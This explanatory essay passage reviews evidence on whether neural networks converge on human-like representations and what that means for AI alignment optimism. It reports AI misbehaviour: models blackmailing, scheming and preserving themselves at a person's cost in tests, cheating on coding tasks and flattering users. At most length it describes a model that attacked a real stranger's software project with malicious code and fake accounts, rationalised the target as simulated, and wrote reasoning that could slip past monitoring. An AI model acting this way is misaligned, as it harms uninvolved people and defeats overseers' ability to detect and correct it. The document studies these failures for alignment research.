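Almost all of this evidence compares networks with each other. One exception is a small study of colour, in which representations based on which colours occur together in photographs, and others learned from text, both arranged colours roughly as human perception does. Huh and colleagues also cite studies comparing networks with brains, but those have the problems described in earlier sections.

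### Why wide networks look alike by chance

Two networks can appear similar even if their representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, both of which affect larger networks more.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Imagine a table $C$ containing the covariance of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, meaning how far the two units rise and fall together across the pictures. If the layers are unrelated, each entry should be close to zero, but with a limited number of pictures it won't be exactly zero. For independent data in which every unit has a variance of 1, the expected sum of the squared entries, or "interaction energy", is

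$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the two layers and $n$ is the number of pictures. Each squared entry averages $1/(n-1)$, and there are $d_x d_y$ of them. With 1,024 pictures, two layers of 10 units have an expected total of about 0.1, while two layers of 1,024 units have an expected total of about 1,025.

CKA, which researchers often report alongside RSA, divides this total by a measure of the variation within each layer. Even after this division, the chance score for random data like this rises from about 0.01 with 10 units to about 0.5 with 1,024.

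Counting shared neighbours avoids this inflation. Each picture has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If the two lists of $k$ neighbours are unrelated, any item on one list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the other, so the expected overlap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{overlap}] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, the chance level is about 0.01 for layers of any width. RSA's chance level also stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, so width alone can't explain the high RSA scores discussed earlier.

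The second reason is depth, because researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer network and a 48-layer network have 1,152 such pairs. In simulations with unrelated networks, the best CKA score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this several hundred times and found the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

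$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

If the best raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best pair would inflate the score again.

The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

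| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures, which are global in that they depend on the arrangement of all the pictures, lost most of their trend. The trend for shared neighbours hardly changed. Comparisons of language models with video networks gave a similar result when the video networks were large enough.

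After the correction, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both global and local measures. But the evidence that global similarity increases as models improve largely disappeared, and the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about that increase.

Gröger and colleagues also used a measure that depends on the exact distances between close neighbours, and it showed no reliable similarity after correction. The models apparently placed the same pictures near each other, but not at the same distances. The team therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than convergence on distances, because networks can have the same neighbours at different distances.

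### How close is a near neighbour?

The ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, which may not be very near. If a set contains only a few cars, a picture of one car and its caption will both have the other cars as neighbours. With many more cars in the set, the nearest picture in a vision model may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model may describe a car of the same make.

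*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with larger sets of pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so agreement on fine detail was possible. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the sets grew.

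Vague captions were only part of the cause. On another set of photographs, longer captions made vision and language models more similar, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the RSA score between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the score between vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

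In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues compared these interpretations in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the ten nearest neighbours being closer together in a larger set. This explains Koepke and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it. The agreement is real at a coarse scale but much weaker at a fine scale.

It is harder to settle whether global structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything. Better models had more links in common, even after the correction for chance, but the trend weakened when the links also had to be of similar length. The paper concludes that the pattern of relations converges globally as well as locally. But Shi and colleagues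 found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to counting neighbours.

They also question whether the global trend disappears. Among the three LLaMA-1 models they tested, the correlation between size and the best CKA score fell from 0.68 before correction to −0.85 after it, because the chance threshold also rose with model size. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families of language models. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

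Their results also show that such trends can reverse when the activations are prepared differently. For one model family, the trend in CKA at the middle layers was 0.70 with the original method and −1.00 with another common one. Until researchers can justify one method in advance, neither number is good evidence about whether networks are converging on a model of reality.

### Four explanations of convergence

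If networks do converge, at least on coarse categories, the world's structure could explain it. So could their shared reliance on human-made data and their similar architectures and objectives.

Human-made data contain human concepts even when nobody adds labels. Photographers choose to photograph dogs, birthday cakes and famous buildings, and usually put them in the middle of the picture. Caption writers mention what they think other people would find worth mentioning. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions matched language models better than other vision models did, and that the match weakened after further training to label photographs. This suggests that the human concepts in the data matter.

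Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues found that training networks on satellite and cell images also made them more similar to the brain, so part of the similarity may not depend on human choices. Training on ordinary photographs had a larger effect, but the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary pictures, which favoured a network trained on similar material.

Architecture is hard to rule out as an explanation because the main comparisons between vision and language used transformers on both sides, and transformers might organise very different data in similar ways. Architecture made little difference in the earlier comparison with human similarity judgments, but that covered only vision models, most of which had learned from photographs taken by people.

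Shi and colleagues studied the role of the objective by comparing pairs of learners in an artificial world of 256 items. The two learners in each pair received the same kind of data but had different objectives. With up to about 270 million examples, no pair agreed on the full order of distances among eight test items. With 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed. The distances themselves still differed, however much data the learners had. In this world, the data determined which items were closer together, and the objective determined by how much. This resembles the pattern Gröger and colleagues found, although the artificial learners are far simpler than real networks.

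Training networks on the same data with the same objective doesn't guarantee that they converge. Shi and colleagues also trained simple linear networks to reproduce their input. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of networks met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours at any finite sample size. Adding a penalty on large weights made agreement reliable once there were enough data. Such penalties are common, so similar training methods may explain some of the similarity between real networks.

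To separate the four explanations, researchers should change one factor at a time and measure similarity to people as well as between networks.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The world's structure | Train on simulated worlds with and without lasting, repeated patterns | Learners agree equally well in both |
| Human-made data | Replace chosen photographs with recordings that nobody aimed or labelled | Similarity to human concepts stays the same |
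| Similar architectures | Compare transformers with learners of a very different design | Agreement stays the same |
| Similar objectives | Train one learner to predict and another to control a robot | Agreement stays the same |

Networks trained on data from non-human senses would be especially informative. Researchers could place sonar and infrared sensors at random points in a forest, train a separate network on each kind of recording, and test both networks on new objects. If the networks grouped trees, rocks and deer much as people do, neither human language nor human photography could explain the similarity. The test should also include categories that matter to people but barely affect the recordings, such as protected and unprotected trees. If a network seemed to distinguish these too, researchers would have reason to suspect the test.

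They would also need to decide in advance what counts as having the concept of a deer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis provides no criterion for what a representation is about. A state that responds to deer and to large dogs in fog might represent deer, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent anything deer-shaped. Even if this state were identical in two networks, we still wouldn't know which description is right. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which an intervention can test.

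### Does agreement extend to values?

Trees and dogs are favourable cases for the natural abstraction hypothesis because they are physical objects with many visible parts, and there are very many similar examples of each. The hypothesis is harder to apply to values such as fairness, which have no shape and whose requirements people disagree about.

Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things those values are about. To value someone's freedom, for example, a person needs some concept of people and of what they are able to do. He thinks such concepts are very likely natural abstractions, and raised his estimate from about 70% to at least 85%. He is less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because people from similar cultures can often infer each other's values, but values can differ widely between distant cultures.

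One argument in favour is that humans are part of the world, and a category can become natural because enough people act on it. A national border may be invisible on the ground, but it helps to predict prices, languages and road signs on either side. Any learner that has to predict human behaviour would benefit from a concept of the border, and perhaps also from a concept of what people care about. In such cases, the world's structure and human-made data are not fully separate explanations of the convergence, because people made the structure too.

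Suppose such a learner looks for a natural latent shared by a person's choices about money and their choices about time. Generosity may influence both, but so may tiredness, habit, fear of embarrassment and the wish to impress a neighbour. The two sets of choices must be independent once the latent is known, so the latent has to include every influence they share. It would describe what makes the person act as they do, without separating what they value from what they would regard as weakness or error. People draw that line themselves, and the theorems don't imply that another learner would draw it in the same place.

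Researchers could test whether values are natural abstractions too by using records of behaviour from several societies. They would train a separate model on each society's records, with moral words removed, and look for summaries that predict choices in more than one area of life. They would then ask people in each society which of their choices they stand by and which they regret. If a simple readout from these summaries separated the two kinds of choice, and also worked in societies it had not been fitted to, that would be evidence that values are natural abstractions. If the models agreed on what people do but not on what people regret, the agreement on concepts like trees and dogs would not extend to values.

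## How much optimism about AI alignment rests on human-likeness?

Some researchers expect alignment, meaning making AI systems pursue what people intend, to be fairly easy because language models learn from human writing and already seem to understand what people value. Others are optimistic for reasons that would apply even if networks were nothing like people. Many optimists use both kinds of argument, so it takes some care to work out how much of their case would still hold if the resemblance were shallow.

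### From human concepts to safe behaviour

The argument from human-likeness has four steps:

1. Networks trained on human data form human concepts.
2. These include concepts of what people value, so developers can pick them out as a target for training.
3. Training makes the network act on them.
4. In new situations, the network goes on behaving as a decent person would.

The first step needs concept tests like those described earlier. The second needs evidence that a network distinguishes what people value from things that usually accompany it, such as what they praise. Suppose graders compare 1,000 pairs of answers and in 30 of them prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident. A model that aims for good answers will agree with the graders 970 times, while one that aims for whatever graders like will agree all 1,000 times. Training on these grades slightly favours the second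 model, even if both have a perfect concept of a good answer.

For the third step, researchers have to observe cases where acting on the value means giving up something else that training rewarded, such as finishing a task. A model that is honest only when honesty is also the quickest way to a high score doesn't provide this evidence. The fourth step requires testing the network in situations unlike those in training, and preferably testing a group of people in the same situations.

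If each step has an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 41% chance. A failure at one step wouldn't show that alignment is hard, though, because developers might achieve it in another way.

### Are language models copies of human thought?

Jacob Cannell, a regular participant in online debates about AI safety, has argued since 2015 that brains and deep networks are essentially the same kind of system. He expects language models to converge on the brain's internal representations for two reasons. One is that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, an idea close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is that a network trained on another network's output tends to copy what that network has learned, a process called distillation. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so Cannell describes them as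 distillations of the language areas of many human brains. He would expect aliens to be stranger than language models.

Cannell doesn't conclude that such models are safe. People all have human representations, yet they aren't automatically aligned with each other. Two agents with the same picture of the world but different goals might well kill each other. He hopes that models pick up human value judgments along with human thoughts, and that developers can influence which judgments they pick up by choosing the training data. He is very confident in the first step of this argument but much less confident in the later ones.

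Critics answer that Cannell's argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor would learn from human data with the same objective of predicting what comes next, yet they say nobody would expect it to think like a person. Cannell replied that it would end up simulating actual human brains. But a system can simulate a person within its model of the world without that simulation choosing the system's plans, just as a novelist can predict what a murderer will do without wanting to kill anyone.

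Multiple realizability is a problem for Cannell's claim too. Critics ask whether a transformer that aliens trained on their own internet would think like the aliens or much like a transformer trained on human text. In the second case, the training text would determine less about how a model processes information than Cannell's argument requires. Researchers could run a version of this experiment by training two networks of the same design, one on human text and the other on logs from computer programs, then using interventions to compare the steps the networks take.

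The same critics give little weight to human-like mistakes, because there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer. The typical slips in the multiplication example show that this goes too far. In the same debate, a participant who thinks language models resemble people making snap judgments proposed a suitable test. Researchers would train people and a transformer to predict the same partly predictable sequence, then compare their errors. Since the sequence would be new to both, the model couldn't have copied its mistakes from human text.

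When critics doubted that language models resemble brains, a defender listed more than a dozen studies, including the 2021 comparison of 43 models, the podcast study, and the study of sentences chosen to drive or suppress brain activity. One critic replied that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the dispute is about how a whole person thinks. That seems right. The studies are also weaker evidence about language processing than the list suggests, because much of the match comes from sentence length and position. Even a perfect match in the language areas would reveal little about motives, which depend on other parts of the brain as well.

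### Human drives or alien drives?

A different argument starts from how AI systems misbehave. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods produce AI systems with preferences very different from human ones, and that such systems would kill everyone once they became more powerful than people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

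In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence for "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests, and in an invented scenario several models chose to preserve themselves by letting a person die. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok praised Hitler's views and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and some chatbots drove users into delusion or suicide.

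Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans.

Cases of models misbehaving in recognisably human ways, such as blackmail, are weak evidence about whether their drives are human-like or alien. A model that learned from human writing will draw on it when it misbehaves, so its blackmail will resemble blackmail in a novel whatever caused it. Suppose that misbehaviour looks recognisably human 95% of the time in a model with human-like drives and 80% of the time in a model with alien drives. If we initially thought the two kinds of drives equally likely, seeing one such case would raise the probability of human-like drives from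 50% to only 54%.

Barnett and colleagues complain that the alien-drives theory explains each new observation afterwards but predicts none in advance. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to their own theory. People have done almost everything that a chatbot could do, so almost any misbehaviour could be called human. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say when the behaviour should stop. For example, most people cheat less when they know that somebody will suffer for it. The human-drives theory would gain support if a model's cheating rose with the reward and fell with the harm to others about as much as people's does.

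Yudkowsky and Soares also propose looking at edge cases, because an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that usually lead it to help will behave alike in ordinary conversations. Barnett and colleagues discount one kind of edge case, the prompts that users design to break a model's rules, because a superintelligent system won't necessarily face inputs chosen to trip it up. But models can also reach an edge case without an adversary, by working on a hard task for a long time.

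### Knowing and caring

A network can represent a value accurately without that representation controlling what it does, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another part of the supplement. They write that ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but will then do so itself. Even if an AI had a concept of goodness worth pursuing, they think nobody knows how to make it robustly pursue that particular concept. A sociopath, similarly, may know which acts others consider wrong without that knowledge controlling their behavior.

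Some evidence supports the optimists too. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an experiment in which a language model could trade on inside information. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trading and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The essay concludes that the model was trying to balance being helpful against avoiding harm, but lacked information about which its users preferred. If that explanation is right in general, telling a model the relevant facts and rules should fix most of its misbehaviour.

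A security incident in July 2026 led to a more demanding test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

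During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was merely a mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers first removed words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

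With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But the clarifications didn't reduce its attacks. With all 16 in place, it prepared, attempted or completed an attack in all 25 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%, but even at that rate its actions would still conflict with its answers.

Like a readout, the direct question shows only that the model could draw the right conclusion from its summary, not that it used the conclusion. The question may have made the model consider something it otherwise ignored. In runs where the tested models attacked, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Even if inattention partly explains the failure, that makes little difference to the optimistic argument, because a person who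 cared about strangers would usually stop to ask whether they were about to harm one.

Inattention doesn't explain the model's reasons, though. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often concluded that the situation was simulated because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also used a correct moral rule to justify breaking that rule, arguing that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person.

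Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should also produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, whether or not they were true, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data. Anthropic found similar problems in separate incidents, where Claude models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

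An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in three of 25 runs. This partly supports the insider-trading experiment's lesson that models mostly follow clear instructions. Three runs is still a lot for a forbidden attack, although the model might follow a rule more reliably if it appeared in the user's original instructions rather than in a summary. The fourth step of the optimistic argument also requires more than obedience to explicit rules, because decent people who discover that their target is a stranger leave that stranger alone without further instruction.

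Other models showed the same discrepancy. Six of the seven models the researchers compared in detail frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three of them, so its size depends on the wording of the question. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment.

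None of this shows that the model's drives were unlike human ones. People also talk themselves into believing what suits them, and the researchers use the psychological term "motivated reasoning" for what they observed. They had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many professional security testers would have carried on given the same notes. But on this kind of task, this model had the concept and did not act on it, which matters more to the optimistic argument than whether the failure was humanlike.

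### Optimism based on control

In "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Critics thought the essay assumed that future systems will resemble today's language models. Belrose denied this and said the arguments apply to a very wide range of systems, as long as developers can optimise the network directly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to a behaviour, whereas a parent or teacher can only reward or punish what a child does and hope the brain changes in the right way.

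Pope has compared three ways of controlling an agent: changing what it perceives, changing how it learns, and interfering directly with its thinking. With an AI system, developers can test millions of prompts, choose all the training data and rewards, and alter internal activations. They can also restore the system to its original state after each experiment. No employer or government has such powers over people. This argument would still apply if networks had no human concepts, and part of it depends on a difference between networks and brains.

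However, optimising a network directly is only as useful as the target is good. Anthropic could adjust every weight in Mythos 5, and the model still attacked a stranger's project. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about the cause, the optimisation worked, but its target was finishing tasks rather than finishing them acceptably. Developers who control the weights can change any behaviour they can recognise and measure, but they need some other reason to expect good behaviour in situations they haven't thought to measure.

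Barnett and colleagues offer such a reason, but it again depends partly on human-likeness. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only select genomes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent acts on the network that produces the behaviour, so they consider it more like human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Their argument depends on human-likeness only in the example of the child, which assumes that networks generalise from their training roughly as children do from their upbringing.

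Their other main argument, iterative correction, doesn't depend on whether AI systems think like people, and neither does Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to it. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults, and Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody will be able to correct a failure after that point. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can today.

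Järviniemi and colleagues also provide some evidence on how well correction works. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
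| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, attempted delivery in 8% and 1% of runs. Correction seems to have worked on the newer Claude models, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may therefore behave less well elsewhere. OpenAI's models attempted delivery more often as they became more capable. However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently when it treats the consequences as real.

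Correcting a failure also depends on noticing it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the separate incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Resemblance to people could make such failures harder to notice, since a plausible excuse is harder to detect than obvious nonsense.

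Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Critics point out that this works only if each generation shares its developers' aims. If systems behaved well only because people could check their work, the process would fail at the first system whose work people couldn't check.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would be a problem in a system that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions in safe ways, which would allow much more error in their other motives. Training on human text still helps, because it plausibly gives models human-like representations of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. His argument depends on models sharing a few human concepts, not a complete set of human values.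 The three runs in which Mythos 5 ignored an explicit prohibition are therefore more troubling for his approach than any evidence that its motives were strange.

### Brain-like learning without human drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the 1% estimate even if an easy technical solution exists, because some developers might not use it. He mainly objects that Pope and Belrose's essay treats the properties of current language models as evidence about future systems, which may learn very differently. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, learning from rewards, making plans and continuing to learn while in use.

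Such a system would undermine several of the arguments for control. Developers could no longer assume that it would stay the same after testing, because its experience on the job would change it. It could also have new ideas without any new input, so controlling what it perceives would be less effective. People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain's learning doesn't erase it. Belrose answered that developers can let the system keep learning in different test environments and observe the result. That would help with changes over days or weeks, but Byrnes is more worried about changes over years, in jobs too varied to test in advance.

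Byrnes also disagrees with the optimists about why children turn out kind. He thinks the main cause is innate drives, which nobody has yet identified and which he thinks would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code to describe. Training on human feedback doesn't supply these drives, because it teaches a network the preferences of adults, which come from both the drives and a lifetime of experience. Some sociopaths had ordinary upbringings, which supports his view. If he is right, the child who learns to condemn moneylending is a poor guide to AI, because the child starts with social instincts that a network lacks.

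Resemblance to people could thus reduce safety if a network shared our abilities but not our motives. A network that learned and planned like a brain but had no innate concern for others would score well on many of the tests of human-like processing, including those of learning order and response times. It would also be the kind of system that worries Byrnes most. Evidence that a network solves problems in human-like steps therefore can't replace evidence about its motives.

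### Human motives can be dangerous too

A network with human motives could still be dangerous. A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay calls the dispute over alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would also be a serious danger. People want different things, and one person's selfish preferences could be disastrous for everyone else if nobody could resist them. Most people behave well when others can refuse, retaliate or call the police. That is weak evidence of how they would behave without such limits, and a very capable AI might face few of them.

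The remark that superintelligent humans would be acceptable also does not specify which humans. Barnett and colleagues compare a typical chatbot to a typical person, neither of which is wildly antisemitic. But companies run millions of copies of a model, and the copies share its faults. If one employee in a thousand would sabotage a project under pressure, a firm of a thousand has one saboteur, whereas if a model has that fault, the same pressure could lead every copy to commit sabotage at once.

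Yudkowsky and Soares add that partly human values need not lead to a partly good outcome. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that has almost all human values but no preference for novelty. Such a system might see nothing wrong with a future in which people repeat the same pleasant experience forever. This thought experiment assumes a system powerful enough to impose its preferences on everyone, so it is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's proposal, in which people still give the instructions and can object to the results.

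The table sets out how much each optimistic argument depends on similarity between networks and people.

| Argument | How far it depends on similarity | Which kind | What remains if the similarity is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are distilled from human thought (Cannell) | Almost entirely | Internal representations | Developers can still influence a model through its training data |
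| Models know what people value, so training can make them act on it | Heavily | Concepts, and the link from concepts to action | Developers can train particular behaviours, with less reason to expect them to extend to new cases |
| Misbehaviour so far looks human (Barnett and colleagues) | Almost entirely | Motives | Serious misbehaviour is still rare in ordinary conversations |
| Networks learn what we train them to do, as children do (Barnett and colleagues) | Partly | How learners generalise | Gradient descent still acts on behaviour more directly than evolution did |
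| Safe instruction-following is enough (Carlsmith) | Partly | A few concepts, such as harm and honesty | Explicit rules and limits on what the system can do |
| Developers can optimise and test networks directly (Pope and Belrose) | Very little | None, unless developers count on good behaviour in untested situations | Nearly all of it, if developers choose the right target and the system doesn't change much after testing |
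| Developers can find and fix faults (Barnett and colleagues) | Very little | None, though people must be able to recognise the faults | Nearly all of it, while failures remain visible and reversible |
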